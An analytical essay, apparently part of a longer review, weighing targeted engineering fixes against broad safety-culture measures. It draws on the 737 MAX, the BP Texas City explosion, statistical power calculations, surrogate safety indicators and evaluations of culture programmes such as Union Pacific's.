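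Boeing's managers set the conditions in which these engineers worked. They were competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists this financial pressure and a culture of concealment at Boeing among the main findings of a congressional investigation.

The FAA was supposed to check Boeing's work. *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (Gates, 2019) reports that in 2015 FAA managers pushed the agency's safety engineers to hand assessments over to Boeing and to approve the results quickly. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) recounts that a government inspector later found communication gaps and processes that did not ensure that FAA staff were independent enough.

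Congress was at the top, making the laws that the FAA applies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the aircraft complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations themselves needed fixing.

Democratic staff wrote that report, and some people interpret the crashes differently. Sam Graves, a Republican congressman, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both emergencies. Even if he was right, the design depended on pilots quickly recognising the effects of software they had not heard of.

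Advocates of targeted measures seem right that a second sensor and a page in the manual might have prevented both crashes. Culture, organisation and surroundings help to explain why nobody insisted on these cheap fixes in time, and the same pressures could have let another bad assumption through elsewhere in the aircraft.

### Layers with a shared weakness

Layers of protection can share a management as well as a power supply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all organisations are well run and each of their layers misses 5 per cent of dangerous events. The other half are badly run and each of their layers misses 15 per cent. The average layer misses 10 per cent, so someone who knew only the average would expect three layers to fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases. The true figure is

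(0.05³ + 0.15³) ÷ 2 = 0.00175, or 0.175 per cent.

Within any one organisation the layers still fail independently. The extra failures arise because an organisation with one weak layer has other weak layers too. If the average miss rate is *m* and the two halves lie a distance *d* above and below it, three layers fail together with probability *m*³ + 3*md*². The second term comes entirely from the difference between organisations, and here it adds 0.075 percentage points. The error gets worse as layers are added:

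| Layers | Expected from the average | True figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.175% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.026% | 2.6 |

The badly run half accounts for 27 of every 28 triple failures, but the model gives less support to broad measures than their advocates might expect. Adding a fourth layer everywhere lowers the overall failure rate from 0.175 to 0.026 per cent. Improving the badly run half so that each layer misses 10 per cent instead of 15 lowers it only to 0.056 per cent. To do better than the extra layer, management has to bring the badly run half most of the way to the standard of the well-run half, at which the overall rate would be 0.0125 per cent.

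An extra safety device may also fail to prevent an accident. Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system in which an operator had to open a relief valve if the pressure rose too high, with a second valve as a backup. One day he gave the command, and a light indicated that the first valve was open. The light showed only that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. Believing it was open, the operator did not open the second valve, and the system exploded. The engineers had been so confident in having two valves that they had not examined the wiring.

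Real organisations seem to differ a great deal in how safe they are. Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of a 1997 book, reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. If three independent layers of defence protected passengers, each layer would need to be only about 3.5 times more likely to fail at the worst airlines to produce this gap. Reason believes that safety culture explains most of the gap, though he accepts that money matters too. He doesn't measure culture separately, however, and because fatal accidents are so rare, some of the gap may be luck.

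### Where the advocates disagree

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was the most pessimistic of these writers. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, he argued that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them, because their parts can interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Dealing with unexpected interactions requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while dealing with fast-moving trouble requires strict central control, and Perrow thought an organisation could not do both. He recommended giving up the most dangerous of these technologies, such as nuclear power, rather than relying on better equipment or management.

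*High-reliability theory* came from researchers who studied organisations with very few accidents in dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought these organisations had found a way out of Perrow's dilemma. Reason describes their solution as a flexible culture, in which control passes during an emergency to whoever on the spot knows the task best, then returns to the usual hierarchy. He adds that this takes a major investment in training, especially of front-line supervisors. High-reliability theory and Perrow's view differ on whether such a switch can work in a reactor or a chemical plant, where nobody may yet know what the emergency is.

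James Reason thinks managers can do little to change what adults value, but they can change what people do at work, and a safety culture grows out of those practices. Such a culture requires staff to be willing to report mistakes, to trust that managers will punish only reckless or malicious acts, and to see the organisation act on what it learns.

His main example is NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. A pilot who accidentally broke a rule could avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, provided there was no crime or accident and the FAA had found no violation against him in the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000. At British Airways, which had a similar policy, reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. Those rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds in the last two of those years. The growth in reporting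 suggests that pilots trusted the system. The drop in serious reports is also encouraging, although it depends on how the airline graded them.

Leveson (2026) criticises others on her side of the debate. She objects that high-reliability researchers identify their model organisations by low accident rates, which does not show that the recommended practices caused those rates. She also writes that organisations following the principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents in 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters cannot show how the principles work in general, since she does not count the organisations that followed them and had no disaster. A defender could also say that these companies had adopted only the vocabulary, but if every failure is explained this way, no accident could ever count as evidence against the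 theory.

Leveson also criticises *Safety-II*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's proposal that organisations should study why things usually go right as well as why they sometimes go wrong. She finds this too vague to use, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as something going right, while polluting the district. She also thinks people learn little from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw gave a patient a massive overdose. Hollnagel's idea still seems useful for finding out how staff actually do a job, which may differ from the written procedure, but it cannot show them how close they are to a limit.

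Leveson wants designers to consider people, rules and equipment together from the start, and to remove hazards where they can. For instance, hospital staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, and she would use incompatible connectors to prevent this rather than rely on policies and practices. This is a specific engineering measure, and it also ranks first in the hierarchy of controls. Much of her disagreement with traditional engineers is therefore about how to find hazards. She says early applications of her methods in healthcare are very promising, but she gives no accident rates to compare them with the older methods, which she credits with making aviation extremely safe.

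### Is "poor culture" a label applied afterwards?

Someone who knows that a plant exploded will look for warnings in its records and will probably find them, because most large organisations have postponed tests, ignored memos and tired staff. Nobody searches as hard through the records of a plant that did not explode. A finding of "poor culture" may therefore add little to the fact that there was an accident.

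The significance of finding poor culture at a plant that had a serious accident depends on how common poor culture is at plants that did not. If, to use invented numbers, investigators would find it at 90 per cent of plants with a serious accident and 80 per cent of plants without one, finding it at a plant would raise the estimated odds of an accident there by only an eighth. If they would find it at only 30 per cent of the plants without an accident, it would triple those odds. An investigation of a single disaster covers one of the plants needed to estimate the first percentage and none of those needed to estimate the second.

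The objection weakens Reason's explanation of the gap between airlines. It also weakens Marais and Leveson's account of drift, since they admit that people may notice the extent of the change only after an accident. Tests of Leveson's methods are open to the same objection. In his MIT thesis, on which his slides are based, Lopes Rose used her hazard analysis on the 737 MAX systems and concluded that it could help engineers find and check assumptions like those behind MCAS. But he already knew which assumptions had been wrong, and Leveson was his supervisor. A fairer test would give the method to analysts who did not know the outcome.

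Advocates can fairly reply that some of the evidence existed before the accidents. The House committee's investigators discuss a survey about undue pressure at Boeing from 2016, two years before the first MAX crash, and Rose says that government agencies and academics already knew that commercial aircraft could have severe design flaws. This makes it less likely that investigators simply read the problems into the record in hindsight, although nobody had used such evidence to predict which aircraft would crash.

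They can also replace the word "culture" with something an outsider could check, such as whether pilots knew about MCAS or whether FAA engineers reviewed a safety assessment themselves. Leveson's method of investigation helps because the investigator asks what each person knew at the time and why the action made sense to them. Investigators who do this carefully are less likely to call a decision reckless merely because it ended badly.

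Hindsight affects targeted measures too. The analysts who judged that terrain warnings would have prevented past crashes already knew where each aircraft had crashed. But engineers could then test the device by flying it towards a hill to see whether the alarm sounded in time. To test a claim about culture in a similar way, someone would have to rate many organisations on stated practices, then wait to see which had accidents.

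## Why the effects of broad measures are hard to measure

Serious accidents are rare, so rating many organisations and then waiting for accidents would take a long time. Suppose chemical plants have one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years (an invented rate), where a plant-year is one plant running for one year. A researcher wants to know whether a programme to improve safety culture halves the accident rate, so she introduces it at half the plants and leaves the other half alone.

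### How many accidents a study needs

The number of accidents varies by chance. If accidents happen independently, the standard deviation of the count (its typical distance from the expected number) is the square root of the expected number. A group of plants with 46 expected accidents could easily have 39 or 53.

Researchers usually want a study to have only a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect if the programme does nothing, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the programme works as hoped. This requires the expected difference between the groups to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference (1.96 for the 5 per cent limit plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance of detection).

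Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a formula for the plant-years needed in each group, where λ₁ is the accident rate without the programme and λ₂ the rate with it:

n = 4 ÷ (√λ₁ − √λ₂)²

The accident rates here are 0.001 and 0.0005 per plant-year, and their square roots are 0.03162 and 0.02236. The square roots differ by 0.00926, which squared is 0.0000858. Dividing 4 by this gives about 46,600. The 4 is rounded up from 3.92, which would give 45,700. Each group therefore needs roughly 46,000 plant-years, in which we would expect 46 accidents in the comparison group and 23 in the other.

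A direct check gives the same answer. The expected difference is 23 accidents, and its standard deviation is the square root of 46 + 23, or about 8.3, so the difference is 2.8 standard deviations. This calculation is still an approximation. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) showed that such approximations can fall slightly short of the intended 80 per cent, and that a method that guarantees it needs larger groups. Real plants also differ in how dangerous they are, which adds to the variation.

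For comparison, 246 American refineries and petrochemical plants supplied figures for 2004 to a trade association's safety report, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US refiners, petchem producers improve safety performance in 2004*. If half of them joined the programme, the study would take about 370 years. Smaller effects take much longer to detect:

| Fall in accident rate | Expected accidents in comparison group | Plant-years in each group | Years needed with 246 plants |
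|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 13,000 | about 100 |
| 50% | 46 | 46,000 | about 370 |
| 20% | 350 | 350,000 | about 2,800 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 6.1 million | about 50,000 |

The operators of a single plant can learn very little about its accident rate from its record. As a rule of thumb, after *n* years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* a year. A plant that has had no accidents in thirty years could therefore still have a true rate of one per decade.

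### Effects spread over many hazards

The problem in the last row of the table particularly affects broad measures. In the invented plant with twenty equal hazards, a valve cut the risk of a gas leak by 80 per cent, while a change in management cut every risk by 5 per cent. The change in management prevented slightly more harm overall.

If such plants have one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years, they have one serious gas leak per 20,000. A researcher who counts only gas leaks needs about 13 of them in the comparison group to detect the valve's effect, which takes 260,000 plant-years. To detect the management change's effect on all accidents, she needs 6.1 million plant-years. The management change is more useful, but detecting its effect takes over 20 times as many plant-years of data because its benefit is a small change in a large and variable total.

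### Delays and overlapping changes

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Most of the following information about the refinery comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

In 2002, a review for BP linked the poor state of the refinery's equipment to a decade of reduced spending on maintenance. Anyone who assessed those cuts after a year or two would have seen the savings but no explosion. The refinery also had nine plant managers between 1997 and the investigation, so a manager could leave before the effects of a decision appeared. Measures that improve safety can take just as long to show results, and many other things change in the meantime.

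Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists safer placement of trailers, a standard on worker fatigue, new safety indicators and more attention to the dangers of chemical processes among the changes that followed the explosion. Moving trailers is a targeted measure, since several people at Texas City were in trailers too close to the tower. If fewer people now die in explosions, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moving trailers and how much from better management.

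It is also unclear how much refineries improved. The Texas Tribune and the Houston Chronicle counted at least 64 deaths at American refineries in the ten years before the explosion, and at least 58 between the explosion and the publication of their list. Even if the two periods were equally long, a difference of six deaths would be little evidence of improvement, because the standard deviation of that difference would be about 11.

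These changes also left no unaffected refineries for comparison. BP had appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its safety culture, and the panel urged other companies to apply its recommendations too (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). In *Impact of BP Baker Report*, Rodriguez (2011) asked safety staff and decision-makers in the chemical industry how the panel's report had affected their organisations and the industry. Their answers can show whether people noticed a change, but no respondent could observe how many accidents the industry would have had without the report.

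### No standard dose

The effects of a broad measure are hard to estimate partly because the measure itself can vary from place to place. Two plants that introduce a "just culture" may do very different things, whereas each patient in a drug trial group can receive the same pill.

The Texas City refinery had a just-culture policy. As written, it resembled what Reason recommends, since it punished wilful breaches of the rules and spared genuine mistakes. But the head of the refinery stepped up punishment to create a "culture of discipline", and according to the refinery's own plan for 2005, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. A researcher who recorded only that the site had a just-culture policy would have grouped it with an airline where pilots reported their mistakes freely.

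The same difficulty arises with high-reliability theory. Leveson counts BP's Texas City refinery among the organisations that followed the theory's principles, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought BP's managers oversimplified risks, which those principles warn against.

Researchers can reduce this problem by recording what people actually do. They might count how many reports led to repairs, or how often managers disciplined someone who had reported a mistake. Their study would then test those practices, and a company that wanted the same results would know what to copy.

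### A cause that everyone shares

Geoffrey Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, based on a 1984 lecture, describes a cause of disease that the usual studies cannot detect. Rose imagined a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find that the two groups smoked the same amount and differed only in susceptibility, so they would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease.

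Rose's real example was drinking water. Within Scotland, where all the water was soft, he saw no relation between its softness and local death rates from heart disease. Across towns in the whole United Kingdom, he found a strong correlation, with more deaths where the water was softer. He concluded that the reason one person falls ill and another does not may differ from the reason a whole population has so much illness.

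The same can happen in an industry whose companies share one culture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every company keeps too few staff at night and that this triples the risk everywhere. Plants with old pipes have 6 serious accidents per 1,000 plant-years, and plants with new pipes have 3. With enough staff, the rates would be 2 and 1. Investigators who compared these plants would correctly find that old pipes double the risk. But they would learn nothing about the effect of understaffing, which accounts for two-thirds of the accidents at both kinds of plant, because every plant is understaffed.

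The Baker panel believed that the failings it found were not limited to BP. If it was right, comparisons between American refineries will tend to understate the importance of culture, because the refineries being compared may share the same failings. Rose's solution is to compare different populations, or the same population at different times. Reason made this kind of comparison between the world's airlines.

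Comparisons between populations also have a weakness, because populations differ in many ways at once. Towns with soft water may also differ from other towns in climate or income, and Rose described the harmful effect of soft water only as possible. His argument explains how an important cause could go unseen, but it is not evidence for any particular cause.

### The injury rate at Texas City

When disasters are too rare to count, people measure a *surrogate outcome* in place of the harm itself. Hopkins (2009) explained in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that an industry may have enough deaths each year to calculate a meaningful rate, but a single site can go many years without a death, so its managers have to count something more common.

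BP judged safety mainly by injuries to individual workers. In July 2004, managers at Texas City told the head of BP's refining business that the site had its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. But leaks and spills from equipment had risen from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004. In March 2004, a pipe burst at a furnace and caused a fire that cost $30 million. By August, Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of that year's losses from process accidents at BP's refineries. Three workers died at the site during the year.

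On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance that year "may be the best ever". According to a BP vice-president, senior executives had considered doing more at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Izundu reported the Baker panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe.

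Hopkins explains that the two kinds of figures can move in opposite directions because most injuries come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, which have little to do with what is inside the pipes. A new handrail, for example, prevents falls but does not control the level of liquid in a tower. Hopkins had found the same pattern at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which had an impeccable injury record before its explosion. He notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely a company flies by how many of its workers get hurt.

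The federal workplace regulator also relied on injury rates. An investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said that it concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998. The government's annual count of deaths in the refining industry includes none of the 15 people who died in the disaster, because all of them were contractors, The Texas Tribune found.

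Leaks would have been a better surrogate because they are common and closer to an explosion in the chain of events. The Baker panel recommended that BP track a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. A simple count could still be misleading, since a hundred small drips may matter less than one large release.

### Near-miss reports and surveys

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The number of reports depends on both how many near misses happen and what share of them people report, so it can rise as a plant becomes safer. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses a year and staff report 20 of them. Managers then start to protect people who report. Near misses fall to 60, but staff now report 60 per cent of them, so the number of reports rises from 20 to 36.

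A low number of reports can equally mean that people are not reporting problems. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records, which showed it. Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing reports with events that instruments log automatically, so that they can measure people's willingness to report separately from the number of dangerous events.

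Researchers also survey staff about how much priority safety gets in their workplace. The answers describe the *safety climate*, which researchers use as a measurable proxy for safety culture. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at the Texas City refinery and interviewed 112. Staff said it rewarded production and meeting the budget before anything else. Many feared a catastrophe, and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants delivered their findings in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

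The survey therefore revealed a danger that the injury rate did not show. But this is only one plant, and staff at plants that never exploded may have been worried too. However, the consultants told the managers that they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. This comparison with their other clients makes the warning more informative, although it was based on impressions rather than measurements.

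Surveys are less reliable for judging whether a programme has worked. If managers spend a year telling staff that safety comes first, more staff will probably say so in the next survey, even if nobody has repaired an alarm. People who fear punishment may also give the answers they think managers want. If everyone at a plant takes the same shortcut, staff may stop seeing it as a shortcut and so not report it.

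### When a measure becomes a target

In 2003 the Texas City refinery stopped counting the completion of process-safety actions, such as repairs recommended after an inspection, when it calculated managers' bonuses. The share of these actions that staff completed fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The drop shows that the bonuses affected completion, but not how many of the completed actions had made the refinery safer. It is therefore not enough to conclude that the refinery should have kept counting them.

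Investigators found many cases in which people had completed only the paperwork. Staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them, and someone had marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. Someone had filled in the form for placing trailers near the tower, though nobody had properly analysed the danger.

A safety figure becomes less reliable when people are paid to improve it. A manager can improve the figure by doing the work it is meant to measure or by changing what gets recorded, and the second is often quicker. People who lose a bonus after an injury have a reason to hide it, as in the incentive schemes that Marais and Leveson describe. Effort can also shift without any dishonesty. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the injury rate may spend the day removing trip hazards instead of checking pipes. In both cases, the figure improves faster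 than safety does.

Some safety indicators are harder to game than others. Hopkins distinguishes the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time from the share of alarms that fail when tested. A plant can complete every test on time even if many of its alarms don't work. The failure rate is a better indicator of the equipment's condition, especially if an outsider chooses the alarms and watches the tests. Companies can also reduce gaming by not basing pay on the figures they most need to learn from.

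### Are targeted measures easier to test?

Disasters are rare, so it is hard to measure the effect of either a targeted measure, such as fitting a valve, or a broad one, such as changing a culture. Aircraft with the new warning device had no terrain collisions in the first years, but this proved little because such collisions were rare anyway. Engineers also do not always measure the effects of their own methods. Chemical Processing's *Safety Statistics Can Get You into a Scrape* asks whether anyone has ever assessed risk before and after a formal hazard review to see if it fell.

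Engineers can test parts without waiting for an accident, which is a large advantage. Managers can test people in a similar way, for example by simulating a rising liquid level in an unannounced drill to see whether the operator stops the process. But while an alarm behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, an operator who suspects a drill may be more willing to stop the process than he would be in a real emergency with production at stake.

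Testing the parts of a system doesn't show whether the whole is safe, as the loss of the Mars lander demonstrated. The value of a test also depends on whether the organisation acts on the result. At Texas City, managers knew before the start-up that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly, but nobody repaired them.

Managers may also choose a broad measure partly because its failure is hard to see. An inspector can see that a valve is missing but may struggle to tell a weak training programme from a good one. In July 2004, the refinery's leaders told their superiors that they were relying on people and procedures instead of new hardware where possible. This saved capital, but they acknowledged that it left less room for human error and would require investment in staff.

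### Unmeasured and ineffective

A study that finds no effect may have been too small. Collecting 10,000 plant-years of data in each group would take the 246 American plants about 80 years. Even with that much data, the researcher in the first example would miss a real halving of accidents about three times in four. If she had initially thought it equally likely that the programme halved accidents or did nothing, a non-significant result should lower her estimate of the chance that it works only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

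Because the effects of broad measures are hard to measure, advocates can fairly argue that missing evidence doesn't prove failure, but they can't claim success either. A programme that is supposed to improve everything should reduce some frequent problems, such as leaks or overdue repairs. If none of these has become less common after several years, that is evidence against the programme, even if no disaster has occurred.

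### Studies that would help

A company could introduce a programme at its sites in random order, a few at a time. At each stage, researchers would compare the sites that had started with those still waiting. A new regulation or a fall in the oil price would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison much. Every site would get the programme eventually, so managers would have less reason to object.

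No company has enough sites to study explosions in this way, but a company could study leaks. The earlier formula requires about 350 expected leaks in the comparison group to detect a 20 per cent fall, and the Texas City refinery alone had 607 in a year. However, leaks at one site often share a cause, so researchers would need many sites, and BP had only five refineries in the United States. Researchers would also have to check that the programme had not changed how staff recorded leaks.

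Researchers can also use *natural experiments*, in which events outside their control change conditions at some sites but not others. BP merged with Amoco in early 1999 and acquired ARCO in 2000, which brought it four more North American refineries. It replaced their centralised safety management with a decentralised system. A researcher could compare the change in leaks at these refineries with the change at refineries that kept their owners. But BP also cut budgets in those years, so the researcher could not attribute the whole difference to the new system.

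A third approach is to trace the causal process. Before a programme starts, researchers write down each step by which it should prevent accidents, then check the steps one by one. Protecting staff who report problems should lead to more reports, more reports to more repairs, and more repairs to fewer faulty instruments. At Texas City, the step from reports to repairs was failing. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33 per cent of the actions recommended by its investigations of process incidents. Checking that step would have shown that reporting alone would not make the refinery much safer.

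Tracing can also yield a rough estimate of the final effect if it reaches something engineers can test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant has three independent layers of protection, and that better management lowers the failure rate of each from 15 to 10 per cent. The chance that all three fail together drops from 0.34 to 0.1 per cent, a fall of about 70 per cent. Researchers would need only about 700 tests in each group to detect the change in a single layer, according to another of Columbia University's formulas. Such tests are far more practical than waiting for 46,000 plant-years of data, but the estimate relies on the layers failing independently.

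## What studies of safety culture and teamwork programmes have found

Most researchers who test culture programmes rely on surrogate outcomes, such as survey answers, safe habits or minor injuries. FAA researchers recently reviewed this work in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026). After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress had required the agency to monitor safety culture in its own offices and in the companies it regulates, so it needed to know what to do where the culture was poor.

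The review drew on studies suggested by specialists and others that the lead author found through Google Scholar. It covered peer-reviewed articles about organisations' attempts to improve safety, sorted by the ten traits in an International Atomic Energy Agency model of safety culture. It found no studies of programmes for two traits, a questioning attitude and sound decision-making. These gaps matter because a questioning attitude means watching for false assumptions, like those behind the loss of the Mars lander and the 737 MAX crashes.

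Beckel and colleagues write that many attempts to change safety culture fail, but they give no failure rate. Nobody could calculate one from the published studies because, as they acknowledge, journals tend to prefer successes. All 17 studies in their summary table had at least some good results, and only four list injuries or accidents among their outcomes.

### Feedback and training

The most convincing of these programmes gave supervisors regular feedback on how they talked to their staff. In a 2002 study of equipment maintenance by the psychologist Dov Zohar, supervisors learned each week what share of their conversations with workers were about safety. Over eight weeks that share rose from 9 to 58 per cent, and the share of workers wearing earplugs rose from 25 to 73 per cent. Both gains were still there five months later. Injuries fell among these workers and rose in the comparison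 group.

Zohar and Polachek later tried something similar at a metal fabrication plant, where some supervisors had two feedback sessions six weeks apart. Outside consultants inspected the plant before and after, and the scores they gave improved only for the supervisors who had received feedback. This is better evidence than a survey, because the consultants were not rating their own behaviour.

Training alone achieved less. Construction supervisors who took a two-and-a-half-hour course said they understood safety leadership better, but their workers showed no measurable change. A one-day workshop at a nuclear processing plant changed attitudes only among leaders and better-paid staff. A course that taught nursing-home supervisors to support employees' family lives improved compliance with safety rules at six months but not at twelve.

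It is also unclear whether leadership training needs to be about safety. Mullen and Kelloway (2009) compared healthcare managers who took a half-day workshop on safety leadership with others who took a general leadership workshop or none. Employees whose managers took the safety workshop rated the safety climate higher than those whose managers had no training, but not significantly higher than those whose managers took the general workshop.

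One programme may have done harm. Researchers taught staff at three Swedish building sites to hold planning meetings before work, and compared those sites with three others. Safety climate got worse at the trained sites and better at the others. The researchers suspected that workers saw the meetings as a drive for efficiency. But two of the trained sites had just gone through layoffs and changes of management, so the meetings may not have caused the decline.

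Beckel and colleagues conclude that programmes work better when leaders are visibly committed to them. In one of their examples, two industrial plants adopted the same scheme for reporting near misses and minor accidents. Only the plant with strongly committed leaders improved, with more reports and fewer injuries that kept people off work. The explanation is plausible, but any two plants differ in many ways, and hindsight can affect judgements of commitment as it affects findings of poor culture.

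### The Union Pacific programme

The most impressive figures in the FAA's review are an 80 per cent fall in risky behaviour and an 81 per cent fall in derailments and other incidents at Union Pacific, an American freight railroad. Volpe, the US transport department's research centre, gives the same figures for a programme at one of the railroad's regional divisions, called *service units*. The results in the full evaluation, *Transformation of Safety Culture on the San Antonio Service Unit* (Zuschlag, Ranney and colleagues, 2012), were more mixed.

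In June 2004 a Union Pacific train passed a red signal at Macdona, Texas, and hit another train. A tank car split open and released chlorine, and the conductor and two people in a nearby house died. This was one of three fatal accidents in the San Antonio service unit in about two years. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, then sponsored a pilot programme in that unit.

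The programme had three parts. Workers used a checklist of safe and risky practices to observe colleagues, then discussed with them what they had seen, without recording their names. A committee of workers looked for the causes of risky practices, such as bad procedures or badly designed tools, and worked with managers to remove them. Managers also learned ways to promote safety other than punishment. The programme began with train crews in August 2005 and reached the rail yards 14 months later.

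The 80 per cent figure comes from the workers' own checklists. On the evaluators' fitted trend line, the share of train crews' practices rated as risky fell from 7.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent by the end of 2007. In the yards it fell from 5.1 to 1.1 per cent. The evaluators also had the observers rate videos and found that experienced observers were, if anything, stricter than new ones, so growing leniency is unlikely to explain the fall. But a video test cannot show how crews behave when no colleague is in the cab observing them.

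Managers separately tested whether workers followed the rules. Failures fell in the first phase of the programme, then rose in the second for every type of rule, including those the programme was meant to help workers follow. Compliance with yard rules had also improved more than compliance with other rules before the programme reached the yards. Zuschlag and colleagues distrust these tests because managers tend to hold them where they expect failures. The objection is fair, but without these tests, the evidence that risky behaviour fell comes mainly from what workers recorded about each other and said in surveys and interviews.

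The 81 per cent fall happened at a single yard, Eagle Pass, which had 27 workers. The table compares Eagle Pass with two other yards in the San Antonio unit, and the whole unit with three other units in the same region.

| Location | Programme in the yards | Change in incident rate | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before and after the yard programme began* | | | |
| Eagle Pass yard | strong | −81% | unlikely |
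| San Antonio yards | moderate | −32% | borderline |
| Laredo yard | late and weak | +3% | yes |
| *Trend over the 14 months after it began* | | | |
| San Antonio unit | yes | −43% | yes |
| Fort Worth unit | comparison | −39% | yes |
| Houston unit | comparison | +89% | yes |
| Livonia unit | comparison | +228% | unlikely |

Eagle Pass had three incidents after the programme started, compared with about 16 expected at its earlier rate. The evaluators' significance test implies that the true fall in the rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 38 to 94 per cent, so the yard probably became safer. But it also got new local leaders just as the programme began, so nobody can tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the programme.

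Across the San Antonio unit as a whole, incidents fell only slightly more than at Fort Worth, one of the three comparison units. San Antonio did significantly better than the three comparison units combined, but only because incidents rose at the other two, Houston and Livonia. Injuries fell at about the same pace in all four units.

The evaluators also made two choices after looking at the yard data. They shortened the period before the programme because Laredo's early figures looked implausibly low. They dropped April 2007 for every yard because managers had brought inexperienced staff into the San Antonio yards that month and derailments had jumped. Both choices are defensible, but a plan written in advance would have given the evaluators less freedom to make them.

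The best evidence that the programme worked comes from train drivers' certificates, which drivers can lose for speeding or failing to stop at a signal. In San Antonio, the rate at which drivers lost their certificates for such offences fell by 79 per cent over two and a half years. It didn't fall significantly in the other units. Losses for offences that the programme didn't target, such as skipping a brake test, didn't change significantly either. One would expect this pattern if the programme worked.

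But the 79 per cent fall is measured from the start of the programme period to its end, not from the years before it. The analysis included 45 lost certificates in the 1,690 days before the programme and 42 in the 943 days after it began. San Antonio drivers lost certificates at a higher daily rate during the programme than before it, though these counts are not adjusted for changes in traffic. In addition, managers decide whether a driver was at fault, so a railroad that became less keen on punishment might record fewer offences.

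A more basic weakness of the design is that the regulator introduced the programme in only one service unit. The statistical tests count every incident as separate evidence, but anything else peculiar to that unit could have produced the same result. San Antonio had new leaders in both management and the unions, and two other safety schemes had started shortly before. It had also just had three fatal accidents, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one even if nothing is changed. Zuschlag and colleagues reply that the new leaders and the other schemes helped to make the programme possible and so belong to it. If so, another railroad could adopt the programme and still lack much of what made it work in San Antonio.

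Results elsewhere varied. A similar programme at an Amtrak site failed. Its steering committee excluded managers, few members took part, and employees did not know who was in charge. In a second Union Pacific pilot, at the Avondale yard, the Federal Railroad Administration reported that the number of cars moved between derailments rose relative to other yards. In San Antonio, the programme took about 0.8 per cent of working time, so even a modest effect might justify it.

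Better relations in one unit also did not resolve problems across the whole company. Years later, the regulator suspended a safety assessment of the railroad because managers had coached employees on their answers, Funk reported in *Union Pacific undermined regulators' efforts to assess safety, US agency says*. The company said the coaching was limited to one department.

### Safety climate and injuries

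Many of these programmes improved the safety climate, as measured by staff surveys. Better survey scores matter for safety only if they lead to fewer accidents, and researchers have pooled dozens of studies to test whether the two are at least correlated. In *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate.

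If researchers compare this year's answers about safety climate with last year's injuries, a link may only show that people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their managers. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Clarke (2006) had done the same in an earlier review, but without separating groups from individuals. The table gives the correlations, where −1 would mean a better climate always went with fewer injuries and 0 would mean no link.

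| Review | Climate measured first | Injuries counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Beus and colleagues, groups | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues, individuals | only one study | −0.16 |

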